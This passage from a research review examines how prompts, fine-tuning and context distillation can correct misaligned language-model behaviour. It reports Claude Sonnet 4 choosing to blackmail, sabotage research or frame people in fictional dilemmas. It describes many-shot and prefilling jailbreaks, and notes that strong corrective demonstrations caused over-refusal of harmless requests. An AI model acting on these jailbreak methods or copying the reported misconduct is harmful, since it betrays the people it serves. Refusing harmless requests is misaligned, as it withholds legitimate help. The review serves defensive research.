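How far the effects of fine-tuning extend also depends heavily on what the training data contains. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct Claude Sonnet 4's bad behavior in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model acts as an agent with a goal and has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity 22% of the time on average.

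| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses written under an ethical instruction | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Every response used for the second row showed Claude declining to misbehave in a situation much like the test, but training on these responses moved the log-odds by only 0.5. The responses used for the third row showed the same behaviour with more open discussion of the ethics, and training on them moved the log-odds by 2.2. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from seeing the reasons for good behaviour than from seeing the behaviour alone.

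The advice data is the best evidence that correction by fine-tuning extends to situations unlike the training data. In those conversations the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so they look quite unlike the test. Training on them matched the result of the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated check of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial here too. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude, misbehaviour was 19%.

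In a related test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied some of the model's good behaviour to the Claude character.

More recently, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at the same company often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the gains in *Teaching Claude Why*, because most of them came from finding the right data, and tens of millions of tokens of plausible data achieved little. A developer who fine-tunes a model on good examples therefore can't assume that its behaviour will also improve in other contexts.

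### How corrections fade

A prompt can lose influence long before it drops out of the context window. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites three studies of this effect. Li and colleagues (2024) found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Robinette and colleagues (2026) found that several kinds of model follow instructions less as conversations lengthen. Yan and colleagues (2024) found that models gradually stop following the limits a user has set and return to their default behaviour.

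This matters most for a model that fine-tuning has damaged, because its default is the very behaviour that the prompt was there to correct.

The usual explanation is that attention spreads over more text as the conversation grows. If every token received equal weight, a 500-token corrective prompt would get 20% of the total after eight exchanges of 250 tokens each, and less than 4% after 50. Real models don't weight tokens equally, and they are trained to give system text more authority, so the actual decline could be much slower.

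*Drift No More?* (2025) proposes that drift during a conversation fluctuates within limits instead of growing steadily. If so, a developer could test conversations of moderate length, see where compliance settles, and decide whether that level is acceptable. If drift grew steadily instead, every corrective prompt would fail in a long enough conversation.

Repeating the correction should help in either case, for example through reminders like those Anthropic may add to users' messages. A reminder also comes near the end of the prompt, where corrective text worked best in the many-shot experiments.

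A correction made by fine-tuning is stored in the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on the model continuing to follow text in its context. Later training can still damage it, as happened when Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless mathematics problems.

Few experiments have measured how long a trained correction lasts when a developer keeps training the model for other purposes. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles, then used reinforcement learning on them. The improvement persisted, and the models continued to get better. But that reinforcement learning was aimed at reducing harm, so it was unlikely to undo the correction. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found training fixes that improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked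 on. Anthropic did not test whether those gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Context distillation and IA2

A developer who has found a good corrective prompt can try to make its effect permanent. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. In the notation used earlier, the aim is to find new weights θ′ such that

P(a | q; θ′) ≈ P(a | c, q; θ)

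for every request q, where c is the corrective prompt. In the simplest version, the developer puts c ahead of a collection of requests and saves the model's answers. The developer then deletes c and fine-tunes the model on the requests and saved answers alone.

The training that backfired on Llama 2 kept the safety prompt in the training examples. Context distillation uses the prompt to generate the answers but leaves it out of the training examples, so the model can't learn to treat it as a signal to comply.

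Training on saved answers keeps only part of a prompt's effect. Mishra and colleagues measured this with Qwen3 4B, using four worked examples per task. They also tested their method IA2 (*ICL Activation Alignment*), which copies the model's internal computation as well as its answers. The table shows accuracy.

| Task | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Trained on saved answers | Trained on saved answers with IA2 |
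|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 56.4% | 76.4% | 66.4% | 77.0% |
| A variant of the same problems | 45.4% | 68.4% | 59.8% | 69.0% |
| Algebra | 21.0% | 60.4% | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| Science questions | 15.4% | 37.5% | 27.2% | 34.5% |

Training on saved answers preserved between 50% and 71% of the improvement that the prompt had produced. Adding IA2 preserved more than 80% on every task and all of it on the two sets of school mathematics. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between runs. With only four training examples, accuracy on school mathematics after training on saved answers had a standard deviation of 18 points.

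IA2 works as follows:

- The model answers a request with the examples in its prompt, and the researchers record the output of every attention layer at each token of the answer.
- They give the model the same request and answer without the examples, and record the attention outputs again.
- They train the weights to reduce the squared difference between the two records.

If A(c, q) is the first record and A(q) the second, the loss is the sum of ‖A(q) − A(c, q)‖² over the training requests. A saved answer contains only the tokens the model produced, while the attention outputs also carry information about how each layer helped produce them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data changed the weights in almost completely different directions from IA2, so running it for longer would probably not have reached the same solution.

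IA2 is unreliable by itself. On the science questions, a model trained only to match attention outputs scored 6.9%, less than half of what it scored with no examples, so Mishra and colleagues combine IA2 with training on answers.

A less demanding alternative is to save the probability that the prompted model gave to every possible token, instead of only the token it chose, and train on those probabilities. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached 36.1%, slightly above the 34.6% it scored with examples in its prompt. On film reviews, it reached only 55.9%, against 77.0% with examples in the prompt.

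All these results concern skills. For conduct, the third row of the Claude table is in effect a case of context distillation. Kutasov and colleagues generated responses with a system prompt that told Claude to act openly, keep to established rules and oppose deception, then removed the prompt before training. The misbehaviour rate was 3%, compared with 15% after training on responses generated without the prompt. This shows that a prompt can improve a trained correction by improving the examples, but because the comparison is between two datasets, it doesn't measure how much of the prompt's own effect the new weights retained.

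A distilled correction should have the same weakness as any other fine-tuning when a prompt fills up with harmful demonstrations. Neither paper tested that.

### Cost, speed and access

Prompting takes less computation than training if the model will handle few requests, but more if it will handle many. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading one, because the computer also has to work out the gradient. Training on 3 million tokens, the size of the advice data for Claude, therefore takes about as much computation as reading 9 million. A corrective prompt of 1,000 tokens passes that total after about 9,000 requests. This comparison leaves out the work of preparing the training data, which can be considerable. Each of the advice conversations went through several rounds of drafting, review and rewriting.

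A prompt's position affects how much computation it takes to process. When every conversation opens with the same text, the company running the model can store that text's keys and values and reuse them. It can't do this for text placed after the user's request, because those keys and values depend on everything before them. Corrective text therefore takes more computation to process after the request, where it has worked best, although the difference is trivial for one short refusal.

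Developers can change a prompt much faster than they can train a new correction. OpenAI, for example, repaired the flattery problem overnight by changing a prompt. Training takes longer because developers also have to collect data and test the result, though the training runs themselves can take only a few hours, as they did for MTSA and MUSE.

The methods also differ in who can use them.

| Correction | Access needed |
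|---|---|
| Corrective text in a message | The ability to send the model a conversation |
| Text after every request, or input cleaning | Control of the software that assembles the prompt |
| Fine-tuning, or distillation from saved answers | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| IA2 | The weights and the model's internal outputs |

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people run it with their own software, without the developer's prompts or input cleaning. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that the changes made by fine-tuning stay with the model, which makes fine-tuning the more useful protection for open models. They also note that anyone with the weights can train the protection away.

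A company that controls both the prompt and the weights can use a corrective prompt to produce training data for fine-tuning. It can add the prompt to the bank-fraud assistant today, save the resulting answers, discard the bad ones, and fine-tune on the rest without the prompt. It should keep using the prompt until tests show that the fine-tuned model does as well without it.

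## What makes corrective examples weaker or stronger than harmful ones?

The same corrective example, such as a refusal, can have almost no effect in one prompt and determine the model's response in another. Part of the difference probably comes from how likely the model already considers a refusal. If a refusal is already likely, adding one as an example should change little, but it should have more effect after harmful text has made refusals less likely. The evidence for this is indirect because nobody has compared corrective and harmful examples under equal conditions.

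### Examples that the model already expects

The clearest sign that corrective examples are weaker comes from an experiment in which Anil and colleagues trained a model to resist many-shot jailbreaking. The questions and demonstrated answers in the training prompts could each be harmless or harmful, but the target answer was always harmless. They then tested the model on four kinds of prompt.

| Demonstrated questions | Demonstrated answers | Did more demonstrations make such an answer likelier after training? |
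|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | No |
| Harmful | Harmless | No |
| Harmless | Harmful | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmful | Yes |

An error-driven learner would show this saturation of the good examples. Under the gradient account's formula, a demonstrated refusal has only 1% of its full effect on a model that already refuses 99% of the time.

But the result may also have arisen because the measure was already near its limit. Suppose that a few refusals raise the probability of refusing from 99% to 99.9%, a shift of 2.3 in log-odds. The negative log-probability of complying rises from 4.6 to 6.9, but that of refusing falls only from 0.010 to 0.001, which would be too small a change to distinguish from noise. Anil and colleagues always measured the kind of answer that the demonstrations showed, so they didn't record whether harmless demonstrations made harmful answers less likely. Extra refusals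 might have added protection that this test couldn't detect.

Anil and colleagues' measure also covers the exact wording of a long answer, so its minimum is above zero, because a model can be almost certain to answer harmlessly while its exact words remain hard to predict. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised training, harmless demonstrations also stopped helping, but the prewritten harmless answers had become less likely, so the flat line in that case can't mean that those answers were close to certain. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model's own style had moved away from the test answers.

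Research on grammar gives better evidence that surprise matters. People who have just read "the teacher gave a book to the student" are more likely to use that structure instead of "gave the student a book". The effect is larger when the structure is unusual for the verb, which linguists call the *inverse frequency effect*. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that learning from errors predicts this, but a structure that merely stays active in memory for a while would not produce it. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested language models for the effect. The models showed it when they read the sentences in a prompt, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can be viewed as error-driven. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also found an inverse frequency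 effect that depends on the verb.

I would not take this as support for gradient descent in particular. A Bayesian learner could show the same pattern, since an unusual choice is stronger evidence that the writer favours that structure. This evidence is also about grammar, which is very different from conduct.

Dai and Patel ran the closest test on conduct, using prompts that mixed harmful and harmless demonstrations. In Llama and Gemma, demonstrations of answers to harmless requests reduced compliance with harmful ones, even though a model already answers harmless requests and should learn nothing from such demonstrations. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations in random order, Llama complied with 15.8% of harmful requests, compared with 33.8% with no demonstrations.

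A predictable answer can evidently still carry information. The trends were the same when the harmless requests were harmful ones rewritten with the same sentence structure, so length and style probably don't explain them.

### Do they become informative again after a harmful context?

Under the error-driven account, corrective examples should have a stronger effect after a harmful context, because that context makes a refusal less expected. Under the simplest Bayesian account, a refusal shifts the log-odds by the same amount regardless of their starting value.

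The experiment by Anil and colleagues can't settle this, because its 20 refusals came before the harmful demonstrations, when the model had least to learn from them. The experiments with SafeEnd fit the error-driven account better, because the same refusal had more effect the later it came, although recency alone would also make later refusals more effective.

Dai and Patel's arrangements have a similar problem. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time when the harmful ones came last and between 22% and 32% in the other four orders. It complied 22.4% of the time without demonstrations, so in the best order the harmless demonstrations cancelled nearly all of the harmful ones' effect.

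With 32 of each kind, putting all the harmless examples after the harmful ones worked no better than putting half before and half after. Sixteen harmless examples at the end therefore did as much as 32. The early ones may correct most of the error, leaving little for the later ones to correct. Another possibility, which is Dai and Patel's reading, is that harmful examples have less effect once other text separates them from the request. Replacing the last 16 examples with neutral text of the same length would distinguish the two explanations.

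Fine-tuned models provide some independent support. Bakman and colleagues gave their misaligned models good answers from the affected domain, and in most cases 32 or fewer of these answers nearly cancelled the damage. The answers contradicted what the models had learned to predict, and the prompt contained no harmful text, so the effect could not depend on whether good or harmful text came last.

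### The advantage of a safe prior

People often argue that correction is strong because safety training has already given models a prior toward refusing. The size of this advantage depends on the requests. The refusal rates that Dai and Patel measured without demonstrations correspond to log-odds of refusing of 0.7 for Llama, 1.2 for Gemma, 1.7 for OLMo and 2.2 for GPT-OSS. Claude 2.0 started at about 5.5 on requests for deception. A prior of 0.7 does little to offset a harmful context that moves the log-odds by six or more.

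In the log-odds formula, a safe prior sets the starting point, while a separate number sets how much each demonstration adds. A safe prior therefore leaves the correction less to change, but it doesn't make each example stronger. If learning is error-driven, the prior even reduces the effect of each refusal example until harmful text has weakened the prior. So a model's prior can favor correction even though each corrective example has little effect.

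GPT-OSS shows why the two numbers need to be measured separately. It hardly responded to harmful demonstrations, which a starting point of 2.2 can't explain. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it to resist many-shot prompts. If that training made it learn less from demonstrations in general, corrective ones may also have little effect on it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The one direct comparison of models with and without safety training comes from Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. They tested corrective demonstrations against prefilling attacks, a class of jailbreak. Vicuna 13B was no safer than a related model without safety training, whether or not the prompt included corrective demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore didn't need safety training to work. However, this is a hard test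 of whether safety training helps, because prefilling attacks work on many safety-trained models.

### Are refusals a compact target?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation for why corrective examples can be strong. During safety training, a model learns to respond in much the same way to many kinds of harmful requests. They argue that this packs refusals into a small region of the model's internal space, whereas harmful answers are spread out. A single refusal would then produce a large, focused gradient in the attention heads that matter for safety, while dozens of harmful answers would produce small, scattered ones.

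Chen, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure any of this. They recorded attack success, over-refusal and the internal states of harmful *requests*, but they report no gradient for a refusal or a harmful answer, and they don't identify the attention heads. The argument is also hard to reconcile with saturation. An aligned model already assigns a high probability to refusing, so the gradient from a refusal should be small, however compact the target. They cite *Safety at One Shot*, where training on a single refusal repaired a model, but harmful fine-tuning had already damaged that model, so a refusal was no longer its likely response.

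The idea that refusals are compact is still plausible. Dai and Patel cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a low-dimensional direction in the model's internal states controls refusal, and that removing it suppresses refusals. In the training experiment by Anil and colleagues, the total negative log-probability was around 100 for harmless answers to harmful questions and about 250 to 310 for harmful answers. These are totals, not averages per token, so the harmless answers may just have been shorter.

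A toy model in the appendix of the same paper shows what compactness could contribute. One attention head averages the demonstrations and passes the result to the final question. If the head gives each of n demonstrations the same attention score, its output is

h = (c / (n + c))·v₀ + (n / (n + c))·v̄

Here v₀ is the contribution from the start of the prompt, v̄ is the average contribution of the demonstrations, and c is the weight of the start relative to one demonstration. (I have left out a matrix that multiplies both terms.) If all the demonstrations contribute the same thing, the distance between h and its limit shrinks roughly as 1/n, so about a sixteenth of the original distance remains after 16 demonstrations. If their contributions vary, the variation averages out only as 1/√n, so a quarter of the initial variation remains after 16.

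The model might therefore need fewer examples to learn from near-identical refusals than from varied harmful answers. But the head still gives every demonstration equal weight, so one refusal among 32 harmful answers supplies about 3% of the total. The refusal would need to receive far more attention than the harmful answers do, or contribute a much larger v, to outweigh them. Both quantities are easy to record in an open model, and measuring them would test the hypothesis better than another attack success rate would.

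### The price of a strong correction

The prefilling study shows that a strong correction can have drawbacks. Xue and colleagues compared plain refusals with demonstrations in which the assistant starts to agree, writes "However", and then declines. The last column of the table is for demonstrations that used several wordings of this shift to refusal. The figures are attack success rates on AdvBench, as judged by a fine-tuned model.

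| Model | No demonstrations | Plain refusals | Change of course | Change of course, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 22.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Falcon 11B | 94.2% | 63.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.2% | 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 84.8% | 63.1% |
| Average of all nine models | 62.0% | 50.4% | 13.5% | 10.7% |

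Plain refusals did little for most of these models, and increasing their number from 2 to 16 hardly helped. Demonstrations that showed a change of course were much stronger, and adding more of them did help. Both kinds of example end in a refusal, but they differed in whether they fitted the model's situation. This is evidence against explaining everything by the prior or by compactness.

The effect was smaller on SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 requests on 45 topics, where the varied demonstrations lowered the average from 57.1% to 39.6%.

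The stronger demonstrations also made most of the models refuse harmless requests. Xue and colleagues call the problem serious and found that larger models were no less prone to it. They give only a scatter plot of harmful against harmless performance, without rates, so one can't tell how many more harmless requests the models refused for each attack they blocked. SafeEnd, by contrast, barely changed over-refusal. The two methods word and place the refusal differently and were tested against different attacks, and I don't know which of these differences matters.

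### Stopping an answer is easier than restoring judgment

A refusal can use the same words for any request, so the model can copy them from the demonstration. But when a customer asks how to recognise a fake bank message, the model has to use its knowledge of fake messages to give a good answer. For this reason alone, I would expect a prompt to induce refusals more easily than good answers.

Refusals are also ambiguous as evidence. Suppose the assistant is in either a careful mode, which refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, or a blanket mode, which refuses 99% of all requests. Both modes are equally likely to refuse a harmful request, so a hundred examples of such refusals would not change the odds between them. A single example of a helpful answer to a harmless request would multiply the odds in favor of the careful mode by 95 (0.95 ÷ 0.01). A corrective prompt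 made only of refusals lacks the examples that show the model when not to refuse.

Fine-tuning has a similar problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the parts of the responses in safety training data. Including a refusal statement increased false refusals, with or without an explanation, and most when the statement came first. Training on explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. Explanations specific to the request did better than generic ones. If prompting works the same way, a demonstration that explains what is wrong with the specific request should cause fewer false refusals than a stock apology, but this is a guess based on training results.

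Prompts can sometimes restore more than refusal. Bakman and colleagues' prompts contained sensible answers to questions about subjects such as privacy, and the test questions also called for sensible answers. Those examples had to come from the affected domain, whereas SafeEnd used the same refusal for every harmful request.

### A matched experiment

A test of whether good examples are weaker than bad ones would have to vary only whether the examples are good or bad. It could start with a safety-trained model that refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests and a copy fine-tuned to comply with 95% of them. Their log-odds of refusing would be about +3 and −3, so across the two models, the starting points would favor neither kind of example.

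- **Examples.** Each request gets a harmful answer and a refusal of the same length and layout. A further set of corrective answers declines and then helps with whatever is legitimate in the request.
- **Number and length.** The number of each kind runs from 0 to 64 in a prompt of fixed length, with filler in the empty places. Filler can itself change behaviour, so the baseline is a prompt full of filler and not an empty one.
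- **Placement.** Harmful examples come last, corrective examples come last, or the two alternate. The request that the model has to answer always ends the prompt.
- **Measurement.** The outcome is the log-odds of refusing, on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look similar. This takes many samples: with 1,000 answers and a compliance rate of 1%, the standard error is still about 0.3.

Layout needs this much care because it can reverse the direction of an effect. When Dai and Patel added the same opening phrase to every demonstrated answer, compliance rose by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo and fell by 19 to 23 in Gemma. Researchers should also test both versions of the model on an unrelated in-context learning task, in case the fine-tuning changed how quickly the copy learns from any prompt.

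The candidate explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Each example carries a fixed amount of evidence | A refusal moves the log-odds equally far in both models |
| Surprise sets the effect | A refusal moves the misaligned model about 19 times as far as the aligned one, and as far as a harmful example moves the aligned one |
| Refusals are a compact target | Refusals move the misaligned model further than harmful examples move the aligned one, and lose this advantage when their wording varies |
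| Recent text has more influence | Whichever kind comes last has the larger effect, and filler at the end weakens both |

(The factor of 19 is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 and holds only for the first example, before the model has moved.)

The closest one-to-one comparison so far is a single result from Wei and colleagues. One harmful demonstration raised Vicuna's attack success rate from 1% to 8%, and placing one refusal demonstration before it lowered the rate to 2%. In log-odds, the refusal reversed about two-thirds of the shift, but at such low rates a few different answers would change that fraction substantially. The other studies each match only some of the conditions.

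| Study | What it matches or varies | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Patel | Number, order, length and style of the examples | The good examples are helpful answers, not refusals, and all test requests are harmful |
| Anil and colleagues | The same model and numbers for four kinds of demonstration | Each kind is tested only on its own kind of answer, and good examples never follow bad ones |
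| Wei and colleagues | Both kinds of example in one prompt | Refusals always come first and are usually outnumbered |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | The same refusal in three positions | One refusal faces dozens of harmful answers, and the best position is after the request |
| Bakman and colleagues | A misaligned starting point | The prompt contains no harmful examples |
| Xue and colleagues | Models with and without safety training, and harmless requests | The prompt contains no harmful examples, and over-refusal has no published rates |

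Dai and Patel's design would need the fewest changes. Adding refusals as another kind of demonstration and harmless requests to the test set would provide most of the aligned half of the experiment.
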